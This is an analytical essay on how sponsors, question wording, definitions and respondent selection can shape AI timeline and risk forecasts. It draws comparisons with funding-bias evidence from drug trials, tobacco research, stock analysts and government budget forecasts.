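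This difference also appears in the raw answers, so curve-fitting doesn't explain it. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), the median researcher asked how many years until a 50% chance answered 20. Among researchers asked for probabilities instead, the median reached 50% only at 40 years.

Wording can have even larger effects on estimates of small risks. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated the risk that AI would cause an existential catastrophe. The estimates were nearly a million times lower when the experimenters first gave examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X".

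That result is a reason for caution about any single estimate of extinction risk, but it may be unusual. AI Impacts' *FAQ* notes that it has been observed only once and that the lower answers aren't necessarily more accurate. AI Impacts' own changes of wording had much less effect. In 2023, its three versions of a question about AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power had medians of 5%, 10% and 5%.

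### Definitions, conditions and resolution criteria

The Forecasting Research Institute set a high standard for AGI. A commercially available system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job. It also has to cost no more than five times as much as the human labor.

Other groups have set different thresholds. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that asked when machines would be better than the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. AI Impacts requires every task, so a single task that is hard to automate can delay its date by decades.

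The institute's date of 2050 also has a condition attached. It first asked for the chance that AGI would arrive before 2100, and the median expert said 80%. It then asked for the year, assuming that AGI did arrive by then. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%.

For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance must reach 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. The experts' conditional chance rises from 50% in 2050 to 75% in 2065, so if it rises in a straight line, it reaches 62.5% in 2057 or 2058. This is a rough estimate because it combines medians from separate answers. But a headline that leaves out the condition makes the forecast look seven or eight years earlier than it is.

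Metaculus gives a much earlier date, but for a much weaker standard. In July 2026, its combined forecast for "weakly general AI" was August 2028. A system can meet that definition by passing a few tests, including a school mathematics exam, an old video game and a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a human. It doesn't have to be able to do a person's job. The forecast for a more demanding question about the first general AI system was October 2032.

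A newspaper could accurately report that forecasters expect "general AI" in 2028, 2032 or 2050. The first two dates come from Metaculus users and the third from the institute's experts, so the definition may not explain the whole 22-year gap. The four-year gap between the Metaculus dates is better evidence of how a definition can affect a forecast, because the same kind of forecaster answers both questions.

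Resolution criteria can also favor a result. The institute's question resolves when more than half of its panelists agree that AGI exists. If the institute recruited more skeptics, a majority would be harder to reach, even if the written definition stayed the same. Metaculus uses tests, which leave less to opinion, but a model could pass them without being very useful at work. A sponsor that sells AI might prefer the tests, while one that wants to calm the public might prefer the panel's vote.

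### Choosing whom to ask

A sponsor can also affect the result by deciding whose forecasts to buy. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme example. Before a talk at Harvard, the organizers asked the audience a slightly reworded version of AI Impacts' question about extinction or severe disempowerment. The median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The rewording and advances in AI since 2023 may explain some of the difference, but people who choose to attend a talk about AI catastrophe are probably more worried about it than most.

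AI Impacts avoids this kind of self-selection by writing to everyone it can reach who has published at six leading AI venues, but its choice of venues still leaves people out. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, complained that the 2023 round omitted the main conferences on AI and ethics, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. In the latest round, researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at these venues.

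Most people invited to the AI Impacts survey don't respond. For the latest round, AI Impacts contacted 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies (10%). It analysed 1,580 of these after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the survey would exaggerate how worried the field is.

AI Impacts has fairly good evidence that its 5% median in 2023 did not come from people joining the survey because they feared extinction. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress. The median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and they are unlikely to have joined out of fear of extinction. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond and tended to expect advanced AI sooner, so their lower response rate would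 have made the survey's date for advanced AI slightly too late.

### Choosing what to headline

After a survey is finished, a sponsor can still choose which result to promote. People who cite the survey make this choice too. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported at least one of the two main dates. Six gave only the date for tasks, and one gave the dates for both tasks and occupations. VentureBeat reported both, but its headline was about the even chance of AI beating humans at all tasks within 20 years.

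Grace and colleagues put both dates in their abstract, and other writers repeated the earlier, more exciting one without anyone needing to pay them. A sponsor that wanted an early date could have funded the whole survey, let AI Impacts publish all the results, and relied on the press to leave out 2116.

Adamczewski argues that reporting the results separately leaves "room for selective interpretations". He combined the answers to the tasks and occupations questions with equal weight and got an even chance by 2073, though he prefers to give a range, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. Combining the answers makes it harder to pick a convenient date, but it also requires judgment. Adamczewski used the median of the individual forecasts where AI Impacts had used the mean, and he had very low confidence that this was an improvement. His date also averages two answers that may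 concern different things.

AI Impacts published his analysis, which criticizes its methods, on its own website and planned to use his code for later rounds. A group trying to protect a favored date would have had little reason to do either.

### The terms of sponsored exercises

Good Ventures' *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament* reports that in March 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended a $121,124 contract with Hypermind, a company that runs forecasting contests, to work with Metaculus on a tournament about AI. Open Philanthropy named four themes for the forecasts: hardware and supercomputing, performance and benchmarks, research trends, and economic and financial impact. These match the four categories that Prieto analysed, so the agreement with the sponsor set the tournament's outline. Neither Open Philanthropy's notice nor Prieto's analysis says who wrote the individual questions or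 whether Open Philanthropy could veto any.

Open Philanthropy gave even less detail about some other contracts. It awarded Hypermind a further $147,180 in the same month, which Open Philanthropy's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting* describes only as funding for forecasts on AI development. It also recommended a $100,000 contract with Metaculus for work on forecasting the future of machine learning. Open Philanthropy usually didn't publish notices for contracts, so the public record may not be complete.

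Open Philanthropy's grants left the recipients more freedom, at least formally. When it funded the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, it listed broad subjects and allowed "other topics". The institute's staff write the panel's questions. They have also asked panelists open questions, such as what AI's main cognitive limitations are, and turned the most common answers into forecasting questions for the next survey. This gives the panelists some influence over the agenda, although the staff still choose the final wording.

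Open Philanthropy gave Metaculus $532,400 for tournaments comparing the forecasts of language models with those of humans. The grant came through a call for projects that tested AI agents on important real-world tasks. Open Philanthropy chose the general subject before anyone applied, and Metaculus fitted its proposal to that subject.

Governments have sometimes controlled the questions completely. IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran a tournament on world politics from 2011 to 2015, in which Philip Tetlock's team identified the first superforecasters. IARPA supplied the questions and gave the competing teams the same ones, which made the contest fairer because no team could choose easy questions. Most of the questions also resolved within months, so even if a question had been slanted, a wrong forecast would soon have become obvious.

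| Exercise | Sponsor | Who wrote the questions | Could the sponsor veto questions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind and Metaculus tournament | Open Philanthropy | Not stated | Not stated |
| Forecasting Research Institute's AI panel | Open Philanthropy | The institute, partly from panelists' suggestions | Not stated |
| Metaculus tournaments comparing AI with humans | Open Philanthropy | Not stated | Not stated |
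| Tournament on world politics, 2011 to 2015 | US government (IARPA) | IARPA | It chose them itself |

A sponsor could shape a forecast by vetoing questions, even if it never wrote one. Suppose a forecasting group proposes 30 questions and the sponsor removes the five most likely to make its own work look unimportant. The remaining 25 could all be fair and answered honestly, but readers would never learn about the other five.

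### The accusation against AI Impacts

Scientific American's article about AI Impacts' 2023 survey contains the most direct public accusation that funders influenced an AI survey's questions. AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, both connected with the effective altruism movement, and some researchers suspected this explained the questions about extinction. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer who studies the movement's campaigns on AI, said more people were objecting to its influence over the agenda for the AI industry.

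Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part after reading the questions. He thought many of them came from the perspective of people who expect AI to end in disaster. Some questions required respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform humans at everything, which many researchers doubt. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it, because AI Impacts asked about extinction without saying how it would happen.

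These criticisms of the questions are reasonable, because an estimate of extinction risk is hard to interpret if one person imagines an engineered virus, another robots, and a third no particular cause. But none of the critics showed that a funder had requested, changed or vetoed a question. Katja Grace believes the public should know whether AI researchers are worried about extinction, and she could have asked about it whoever was paying.

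AI Impacts says in its FAQ that it has little reason to please funders because money for this kind of survey has been easy to find. But the money may be easy to find because funders like the questions, in which case they could influence the field by choosing to fund AI Impacts, without interfering in its work.

AI Impacts has other, better evidence that its funders did not shape its survey. It has used almost the same questions since 2016, so it could not have reworded them each year to suit a funder. It asked half of the respondents about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before mentioning extinction. It spent much of the survey's funding on paying respondents $50 each, partly so that people with no strong interest in AI risk would take part. It also kept asking about occupations, even though those questions produced much later forecasts for full automation.

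### The case for letting sponsors choose

Sponsors usually pay for forecasts because they have decisions to make. A foundation dividing its money between AI safety and pandemic prevention needs forecasts about both. If it left the topics entirely to the forecasters, it might pay for excellent forecasts it couldn't use. Coefficient Giving openly tied its Forecasting Fund's tournaments to its other work.

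Readers can also adjust for a question's wording if they can see exactly what was asked. Someone who distrusts the tasks question can use the date for occupations instead, and someone who finds the institute's definition of AGI too strict can treat 2050 as a late estimate. AI Impacts made this easier by asking several versions and publishing all the results. If a group asks only one version, readers have to guess how much the wording mattered.

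A sponsor might pay for ten well-written questions about AI disasters and none about AI preventing disasters, much as a drug company can decide which treatments researchers compare. Readers couldn't tell from the ten questions that anything had been left out. Forecasting groups could reveal such omissions by publishing the questions they proposed but didn't ask, along with who rejected each one and why.

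## What does research on other fields show about funding and conclusions?

Research in other fields has mostly found that published conclusions tend to favour the funder's interests, though the size of the effect varies widely. Company-sponsored drug and device studies are about 27% more likely to favour the company's product, while reviews of passive smoking by people with tobacco industry ties were about seven times as likely as other reviews to call it harmless. Stock analysts and government forecasters are the closest parallels to AI forecasters because they also make predictions. Both groups showed more bias in forecasts that take years to check.

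### Drug trials, soft drinks and passive smoking

Medicine has the largest body of evidence. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical review network Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

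Lundh and colleagues measured the effect with a risk ratio, or relative risk. This is the share of sponsored studies with a certain result, divided by the share of other studies with the same result. For results that showed the treatment working, the ratio was 1.27. Suppose 50 out of every 100 independent trials favour a new drug. The number of company trials that favour it would then be about

50 × 1.27 ≈ 64 out of 100.

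Company funding is associated with about 14 extra favourable trials, for a total of 64. The other 50 would probably have favoured the drug anyway, so a reader who ignored all 64 would discard mostly sound results. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio, 1.17 to 1.37, corresponds to about 58 to 69 favourable trials.

Sponsored studies were also more likely to have favourable overall conclusions (a ratio of 1.34), though Lundh and colleagues rated this evidence as low quality. Only four of their papers covered harmful side effects, and the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so the effect could be in either direction.

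Many studies report odds ratios instead, which can make the same difference look much larger. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. Of the 303 that industry alone funded, 279 (92%) favoured the sponsor's treatment, compared with 85 of the 106 (80%) that also had other funders. The odds ratio is

(279 / 24) / (85 / 21) ≈ 2.9,

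which sounds as if industry-only trials were almost three times as likely to be favourable. The risk ratio is only 92 / 80 ≈ 1.15. All of these trials had some industry money, so the comparison may understate the effect of having any.

*Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses an analysis by Lesser and colleagues of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. None of the 16 intervention studies funded entirely by industry had an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the 19 others. If funding made no difference, the chance of all seven unfavourable results falling among those 19 would be less than 1%.

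The effect was much larger in a study of passive smoking. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) looked at 106 review articles, which summarize other people's research. Of the 31 by authors with tobacco industry ties, 29 concluded that passive smoking wasn't harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75, a risk ratio of about 7.

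One possible reason for the difference is that a review gives its author more freedom than a trial does. The author decides which studies to include and how much weight to give each. A forecaster estimating when AI will match humans has similar freedom. Some of the effect may also come from selection, because tobacco companies could choose scientists who already doubted the danger.

Bero also co-wrote the Cochrane review, and people who study funding effects can have an intellectual stake in the results. But Lesser and colleagues found the same pattern without her, as did several economists who study financial analysts.

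### How sound methods can still give biased results

Lundh and colleagues found little sign that the results in medicine come from companies running sloppy trials. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most standard checks, including how they assigned patients to treatments. They did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment. The reviewers concluded that the standard checks couldn't explain the bias.

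A company can get a favourable result without breaking any of the rules that these checks cover. Suppose it wants to promote a new painkiller. It can test the drug against a low dose of an older one, which makes the new drug look strong. It can measure pain after two hours if its drug works quickly but wears off by evening. It can also describe a small improvement as "effective relief". The trial could be randomized, blinded and honestly analysed, and still mislead a doctor deciding which drug to prescribe.

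Some evidence supports the last of these steps. Conclusions matched the study's own results less often in sponsored studies than in other studies, with a ratio of 0.83. TranspariMED (2017), which covered the Cochrane review, lists the framing of questions and selective reporting among the ways sponsors can influence outcomes.

Sponsors can also affect which studies get done. In *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*, Fabbri, Lai and colleagues (2018) reviewed research on the initial stage of a study, when researchers define its purpose and frame its questions. Of the 36 articles they identified, 19 showed that industry tends to favour research on products, processes or activities that companies can sell, according to the University of Sydney (2018). Many of the 36 articles probably exist because someone already suspected corporate influence, so this proportion isn't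 an estimate of how often companies distort research agendas.

AI benchmarks have the same weakness. Google's system set its FrontierMath record without Epoch's usual limits on text, and an outsider who checked only the grading would not have noticed.

### Stock analysts and their banks' clients

When a company first sells shares to the public, it hires an investment bank, the underwriter, to manage the sale. The same bank often employs analysts who advise investors on which shares to buy. Investors want accurate advice, but the company wants praise and may take its next deal to another bank if the analysts don't provide it.

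*Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) reports that analysts who helped win underwriting business could earn bonuses two to four times as large as those of analysts who didn't. An internal memo at Morgan Stanley set out a policy that "we do not make negative or controversial comments about our clients".

Michaely and Womack studied 391 companies that went public in the United States in 1990 and 1991. These companies received 214 "buy" recommendations within a year of listing, 112 from the lead underwriter's analysts and 102 from analysts at other firms. Michaely and Womack then compared each share's return with the returns of similar-sized companies.

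In the year after a recommendation, shares recommended by the underwriters' analysts did 5.3 percentage points worse than those of similar companies, while the other analysts' picks did 13.1 points better. Adjusting for company size, industry and timing reduced the gap from 18.4 points to 15.5. The underwriters' analysts also tended to recommend shares that had recently fallen, when their clients most needed help. In the 30 trading days before a recommendation, their picks had lost 1.6% relative to similar companies, while the other analysts' picks had gained 4.1%.

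Differences in skill between banks don't explain this well. At 12 of the 14 main banks, analysts' picks did better when another bank had managed the company's listing than when their own bank had.

Lin and McNichols (1998), in *Underwriting relationships, analysts' earnings forecasts and investment recommendations*, compared different kinds of predictions. They looked at 2,400 share sales by companies that were already public, and matched forecasts from the lead underwriter's analyst with an outside analyst's forecasts for the same company. These are the averages before the sale:

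| Prediction | Lead underwriter's analysts | Unaffiliated analysts |
|---|---|---|
| This year's earnings, as a share of the stock price | 7.04% | 7.09% |
| Next year's earnings, as a share of the stock price | 9.88% | 9.80% |
| Long-term earnings growth | 21.29% | 20.73% |
| Share of ratings that were "strong buy" | 47.0% | 37.4% |
| Share of ratings that were "sell" or "strong sell" | 0.7% | 5.8% |

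Underwriters' analysts and other analysts made nearly identical earnings forecasts, which investors can check within a year or two. The underwriters' analysts were slightly more optimistic about five-year growth and gave much more favorable ratings, which often have no date by which anyone could show they were wrong. Lin and McNichols suggest that investors have more trouble detecting manipulation in growth forecasts and ratings, so analysts risk less by manipulating them.

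In AI forecasting, a group's good record of predicting benchmark scores a year ahead is therefore weak evidence that its forecast for 2045 is unbiased. The group could be careful with the benchmark forecasts because people will check them, and still slant the forecast for 2045.

### Were the analysts pressured or already optimistic?

A company may hire the bank whose analyst already views it most favorably. That analyst would then be too optimistic even if no one pressured her. Similarly, a funder may pick forecasters who already share its views. An analyst who has helped sell a company's shares may also become attached to the company and ignore bad news.

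Michaely and Womack asked 26 finance professionals to choose between pressure and selection as the explanation. Twenty-three chose pressure, including 10 of the 13 who worked in investment banking and had reason to prefer selection, the more innocent explanation. The respondents could have been wrong, however, and some may have been repeating what they had read in the press.

The timing of ratings gives more direct evidence. Three years before a share sale, lead underwriters' analysts rated the company about 0.2 points higher than other analysts did on a five-point scale. The gap rose to 0.5 points in the six months before the sale and fell to 0.1 points about two years after it. This pattern would appear if analysts were trying to win and keep a client. It would also appear if companies chose a bank when its analyst was most enthusiastic, and Lin and McNichols say their data fit both explanations.

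A better test is how quickly analysts respond to bad news. An honest optimist should lower her rating about as quickly as other analysts do, while an analyst who wants to keep a client would delay. The same test could work for AI forecasters if they all dated their forecasts and updated them regularly.

Later studies reached different conclusions about how much harm these conflicts did. Unlike Michaely and Womack, Lin and McNichols found no difference between the returns after recommendations by underwriters' analysts and those after recommendations by other analysts. Lin and McNichols studied established companies, about which investors already knew more, and stopped counting returns when an analyst changed the recommendation. Underwriters' analysts may also have had better information about their clients, which could have offset some of their bias.

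*Conflict or Credibility* argues that these conflicts helped investors, because favourable research conveyed good inside information that companies couldn't easily publish themselves. If that were the main effect, the underwriters' picks should have outperformed other analysts' picks, but in Michaely and Womack's data they did much worse.

Other work suggests that the bias could be larger than these comparisons show. Agrawal and Chen (2008) point out in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter* that analysts also face pressure to please companies that might become clients. Some supposedly independent analysts may therefore have been optimistic too, which would make the measured gap too small. *Equity Underwriting Relationships and Analyst Independence in Europe* reports that underwriters' analysts were more optimistic about their banks' clients even in their earnings forecasts.

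AI evaluators can face the same pressure from potential clients. A group that has never worked for Google might still judge Google's models leniently if it hoped for a future contract. Comparing paid evaluators with unpaid ones would miss this.

### Government and IMF forecasts

Governments forecast their own economic growth and budgets, and an optimistic forecast lets them cut taxes or spend more without seeming reckless. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) studied such forecasts in 33 countries and found that they were too optimistic on average, and more so during booms.

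The bias also grew with the length of the forecast. A chart in de Rugy's *Excessive Optimism in Official Budget Forecasts* shows that budget balances fell short of forecasts by an average of 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead.

Bad luck could explain some of this. If a financial crisis surprises everyone, honest forecasts made before it will look too optimistic, especially those made furthest in advance. But bad luck doesn't explain why forecasts clustered around a political target. European Union rules limit budget deficits to 3% of GDP, and this limit seems to have made the optimism worse. According to *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, every year until the 2010 crisis, most euro countries predicted that their deficits would fall below 3%, even when they were above it.

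AI developers could face a similar temptation if their safety rules required expensive precautions above a certain capability score. A forecast just below that score would let them postpone the expense.

Chile may have found a way to keep its official budget forecasts from being too optimistic. Since 2000, independent panels of experts have estimated the long-run trends behind the budget, so these estimates no longer come from people who would benefit from optimistic ones. The government still controls its spending. Frankel reports that Chile's official forecasts have not been overly optimistic, even in booms, and that the country ran surpluses during the expansion of 2002 to 2007. However, Chile is only one country, and a government willing to set up such panels may have been more careful to begin with.

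The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is a useful case because governments fund it and it has no product to sell. *The Political Economy of IMF Forecasts* (Dreher, Marchesi and Vreeland, 2008) studied its forecasts for 157 countries from 1999 to 2005. The IMF predicted lower inflation for countries that voted with the United States, its largest shareholder, in the UN General Assembly. It also tended to underestimate inflation in countries that owed it a lot relative to the size of their economies.

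Countries that vote with the United States may differ from others in ways that are hard to measure, so the votes may not have caused the lower forecasts. But the pattern is a reason not to assume that funders affect conclusions only when they sell something, since a philanthropist can also have friends, past decisions and a reputation to protect.

### Forecasters who gain from attention

Some forecasters can benefit from an unusual prediction even if nobody pays for a particular answer. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum, 1999) models forecasters whose employers reward them both for accuracy and for the publicity they get when they are right.

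Suppose ten economists all believe the economy has a 50% chance of growing by 2%, a 30% chance of growing by 3% and a 20% chance of growing by 1%. Those who predict correctly will share publicity worth $100,000. If all ten predict 2%, each can expect 0.5 × $100,000 / 10 = $5,000. An economist who switches to 3% would get all the publicity if she were right, so she can expect 0.3 × $100,000 = $30,000.

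Others will switch too, until five predict 2%, three predict 3% and two predict 1%. Each then expects $10,000, and nobody gains by changing. Half of them now publish a number they don't think is the most likely, but the average of all ten forecasts is 2.1%, which is the growth they all expect. The average is therefore a better guide for readers than any single economist's forecast.

Laster and colleagues found support for their model in twenty years of American forecasts. Forecasters at independent firms, which had the most to gain from publicity, made the forecasts furthest from the average.

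AI forecasters also compete for attention, and many need it to attract donors, clients or readers. Their incentive to stand out may be stronger than in the model, because someone who predicts human-level AI by a distant date can become famous long before the prediction can be checked. Averaging forecasts helps less with AI, because there are few forecasting groups and journalists tend to quote the boldest one.

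### Do technology companies resemble tobacco companies?

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, 2021) argues that large technology companies, like tobacco companies before them, fund universities partly to appear socially responsible, influence what academics study and find sympathetic researchers. It also reports that much of the computer science faculty at several leading universities had received money from large technology companies.

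The comparison shows how a company can benefit from academic funding without asking anyone to change a result. However, counting how many researchers took money doesn't show whether the money affected their work. Barnes and Bero compared the conclusions of reviewers with and without tobacco ties, but the comparison of faculty funding didn't examine researchers' conclusions in this way.

The AI industry also differs from the tobacco industry. Tobacco companies spent decades denying a danger that scientists had established, whereas researchers still disagree about how dangerous AI will become. Some AI companies publicly warn about the risks of their own products. Few lung researchers needed a tobacco company's laboratory, but technology companies employ many of the best AI researchers and own the most powerful models, so academics who refused to work with them would lose access to much of what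 they want to study.

### Which findings carry over to AI forecasting?

Different ties in AI forecasting resemble different cases:

| Tie in AI forecasting | Closest parallel | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| An evaluator wants more work from an AI developer | Analysts at underwriting banks | Developers may want high scores for ability but low ones for danger |
| A group depends on a philanthropist | The IMF and its largest shareholder | The donor may have no preferred result on a particular question |
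| A sponsor chooses the questions | Industry's influence on research agendas | A philanthropist isn't trying to sell a product |
| A forecaster needs publicity | Economists at independent firms | Nobody may know who was right for decades |

The parallel with stock analysts is strongest for groups that do paid work for developers, such as Apollo Research and Epoch AI. Repeat business matters to both. Lin and McNichols found that a lead underwriter kept that role in about 65% of a company's later share sales, so one harsh report could lose a bank several deals. The equivalent for METR would be losing access to unreleased models.

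The evidence is weakest for philanthropists, who provide most of the money in AI forecasting. A drug company wants its drug to look good, so researchers can count favourable results. It is less clear whether a foundation worried about AI would prefer a forecast of fast or slow progress, and researchers can't calculate a risk ratio without knowing which result counts as favourable.

Researchers have also studied non-commercial funders less than commercial ones. ESWI's *How governments influence public health research* describes a review that aimed partly to find out how much has been written about government influence and where the gaps are. Its authors warn that government involvement can lead research to depart from normal academic practice. But a government that wants to defend its health policy has a clearer stake in the findings than a foundation that wants to know when AI will automate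 research.

Applying the 27% from drug and device studies to AI forecasts would therefore be a mistake. Even if the effect were the same size, researchers would struggle to detect it. Suppose 50% of independent forecasts predict fast progress, compared with 63.5% of forecasts with a certain kind of funding. Researchers would need about 207 forecasts of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. In practice they would need even more, because a handful of groups produce most AI forecasts, and forecasts from the same group tend to share its assumptions.

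## Do funding ties show up in AI forecasts?

No known published study compares AI forecasts by who paid for them. The closest studies compare forecasters by employer, and they show little difference between the forecasts of people at AI companies and those of people elsewhere. Groups that share a main funder can disagree strongly, especially about economic growth, and their errors don't consistently favour their funders. This evidence doesn't rule out bias, because the samples are small and funders may have picked forecasters who already agreed with them.

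### Comparisons by employer

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel provides the most direct comparison. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, policy researchers and technical staff at leading AI companies. Differences between the groups were small and rarely statistically significant. If a salary or shares from an AI company pushed people towards forecasting fast progress, the industry group should have stood out.

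Murphy and colleagues report that the heads of AI companies predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, a forecast that most of the panel rejects. Financial interest may explain the difference, since company heads gain more than anyone from exciting investors. But people who expect human-level AI within a few years are also more likely to start an AI company, and company heads can see models that nobody outside their companies has tested.

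AI Impacts' 2023 survey also shows little difference by employer. Grace and colleagues found that researchers in industry and academia both gave a median 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or a similar disaster. Industry researchers gave a slightly higher median chance of human-level AI having an extremely good overall outcome, at 12.75% compared with 10% among academics. Where respondents had studied mattered more, as those with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task 11 years earlier than everyone else did. Grace and colleagues broke down these dates by region, experience and citations, but apparently not by employer, which would have been more useful here.

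Small samples can hide real differences. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists but only 27 people from AI companies and 25 who work on AI policy. The middle half of these AI specialists put the chance of slow AI progress by 2030 anywhere from 16.5% to 60%. If the answers roughly follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is about

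(60 − 16.5) / 1.35 ≈ 32 percentage points.

The difference between the average answers of 27 company employees and 25 policy specialists would then have a standard error of

32 × √(1/27 + 1/25) ≈ 8.9 points.

A study has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of about 2.8 standard errors, which is 25 points here. If company employees were 15 points less likely than policy specialists to expect slow progress, a survey of this size would usually miss it. Karger and colleagues also combined the two groups in most of their analyses.

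Academics are also an imperfect comparison group. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), the large majority of computer science faculty have at some point worked for or received money from large technology companies. It also reports that five of the 17 authors of a well-known article on AI policy had business ties that the article didn't disclose. A survey that sorted people by their university jobs could easily put someone with such ties in the academic group.

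Industry funding of academics makes any effect of that money look smaller when surveys compare academics with industry researchers. Suppose industry money makes a researcher's forecast five years earlier, and everyone in industry and 60% of academics have received some. The academics' average forecast would be three years earlier than without the money, so a survey would show a gap of two years instead of five.

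In some surveys, readers can't check whether people with financial ties answered differently. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, for example, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. They acknowledge that some panelists may work for organizations with an interest in AI, but argue that anonymity and averaging limit the effect of those interests. Anonymity does remove some of the pressure to please an employer, but biased answers still enter the average.

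Employers may influence researchers' opinions about policy more than their forecasts. Tech Brew (2025) reported that researchers in the AI industry were more permissive than others about what AI companies should be allowed to do. Rules on AI companies affect their staff directly, but an employee gains very little from predicting in a survey that AI will arrive in 2035 rather than 2045.

### Do groups with the same funder agree?

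Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, paid for much of the work behind three prominent forecasts. Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, expected AI to be able to do nearly all remote work by around 2045. For machines outperforming humans at every task, the date in AI Impacts' 2023 survey was 2047. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave 2050 for artificial general intelligence. These dates are fairly close, but that may be a coincidence, because the forecasts are about different milestones and medians depend heavily on how questions are worded.

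The same funder's grantees disagree much more about economic growth. Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, at Epoch, gave roughly even odds that growth would become explosive by 2100 if AI could broadly replace human labour. Karger and colleagues, whose survey Open Philanthropy also funded, asked what would happen if AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. In that scenario, the median economist expected the American economy to grow by 3.5% a year in the late 2040s, and the median AI specialist expected 5.3%. No group's median was close to the 30% that Tom Davidson had discussed in 2021, when he worked at Open Philanthropy. The survey covers a shorter period than Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate, but its results suggest that the funder's grantees did not all agree with its staff.

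Experts on a single panel also disagree. A quarter of Murphy and colleagues' experts thought AI-discovered drugs would bring in most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while another quarter put the share below 10%. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the panel, and its funding didn't produce a uniform answer. But the panelists don't depend on Open Philanthropy for their careers, so this is weaker evidence about groups that do.

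Official economic forecasts offer a rough comparison, because AI funders don't pay the people who make them. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year from 2025 to 2029. Eight of nine forecasts by government agencies, banks and other institutions were between 1.9% and 2.1%. For the late 2040s, the economists again expected 2.5%, while the two available official forecasts were 1.3% and 1.6%.

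The survey's higher growth forecasts are more likely to come from its questionnaire than from its funder's belief that AI will transform the economy. Participants saw historical data, and growth had averaged 2.4% over the previous five years, so many may have started from that number. Superforecasters and members of the public who took the same survey also expected near-term growth of 2.4% or 2.5%, and the members of the public had no special connection to AI.

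The AI Futures Project, funded mainly by SFF and an unnamed donor, has published much earlier dates than the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. In its best-known scenario, AI overtakes people within a few years, though the group said on Manifund that it might write another ending with longer timelines to show that it wasn't confident in such early dates. Funding probably didn't cause the difference, because the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, already expected rapid progress years before the group existed, and SFF also funds Epoch AI, where forecasts have been much less dramatic.

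Some donors also support forecasts they disagree with. Neel Nanda, who distributes other people's money through Manifund, gave the AI Futures Project a token donation even though he described *AI 2027* as "substantially faster than I predict". He called the donation a bet on the team's judgment. Donors who think like him weaken the link between funding and conclusions, but a small gift is weak evidence of how the group's main funders decide what to support.

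### Do the errors favour the funders?

A biased forecaster should make more mistakes in the funder's preferred direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes from recent benchmark results that its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. In 2025, for example, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 75% on the easier tiers of the FrontierMath benchmark by 2030, and only 23% of experts expected a score of at least 90%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all the problems in the hardest tier. Epoch's corrections to the benchmark also raised scores, but they can't explain such a large miss.

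The institute depends on Coefficient Giving for funding, and Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects fast AI progress to continue. The institute's expert panel predicted slower progress than the benchmark results showed, which is the opposite of the error that bias toward the funder's outlook would produce. The institute's comment that the experts' forecasts were too slow agrees with that outlook, but the benchmark results support the comment, so it is poor evidence of bias.

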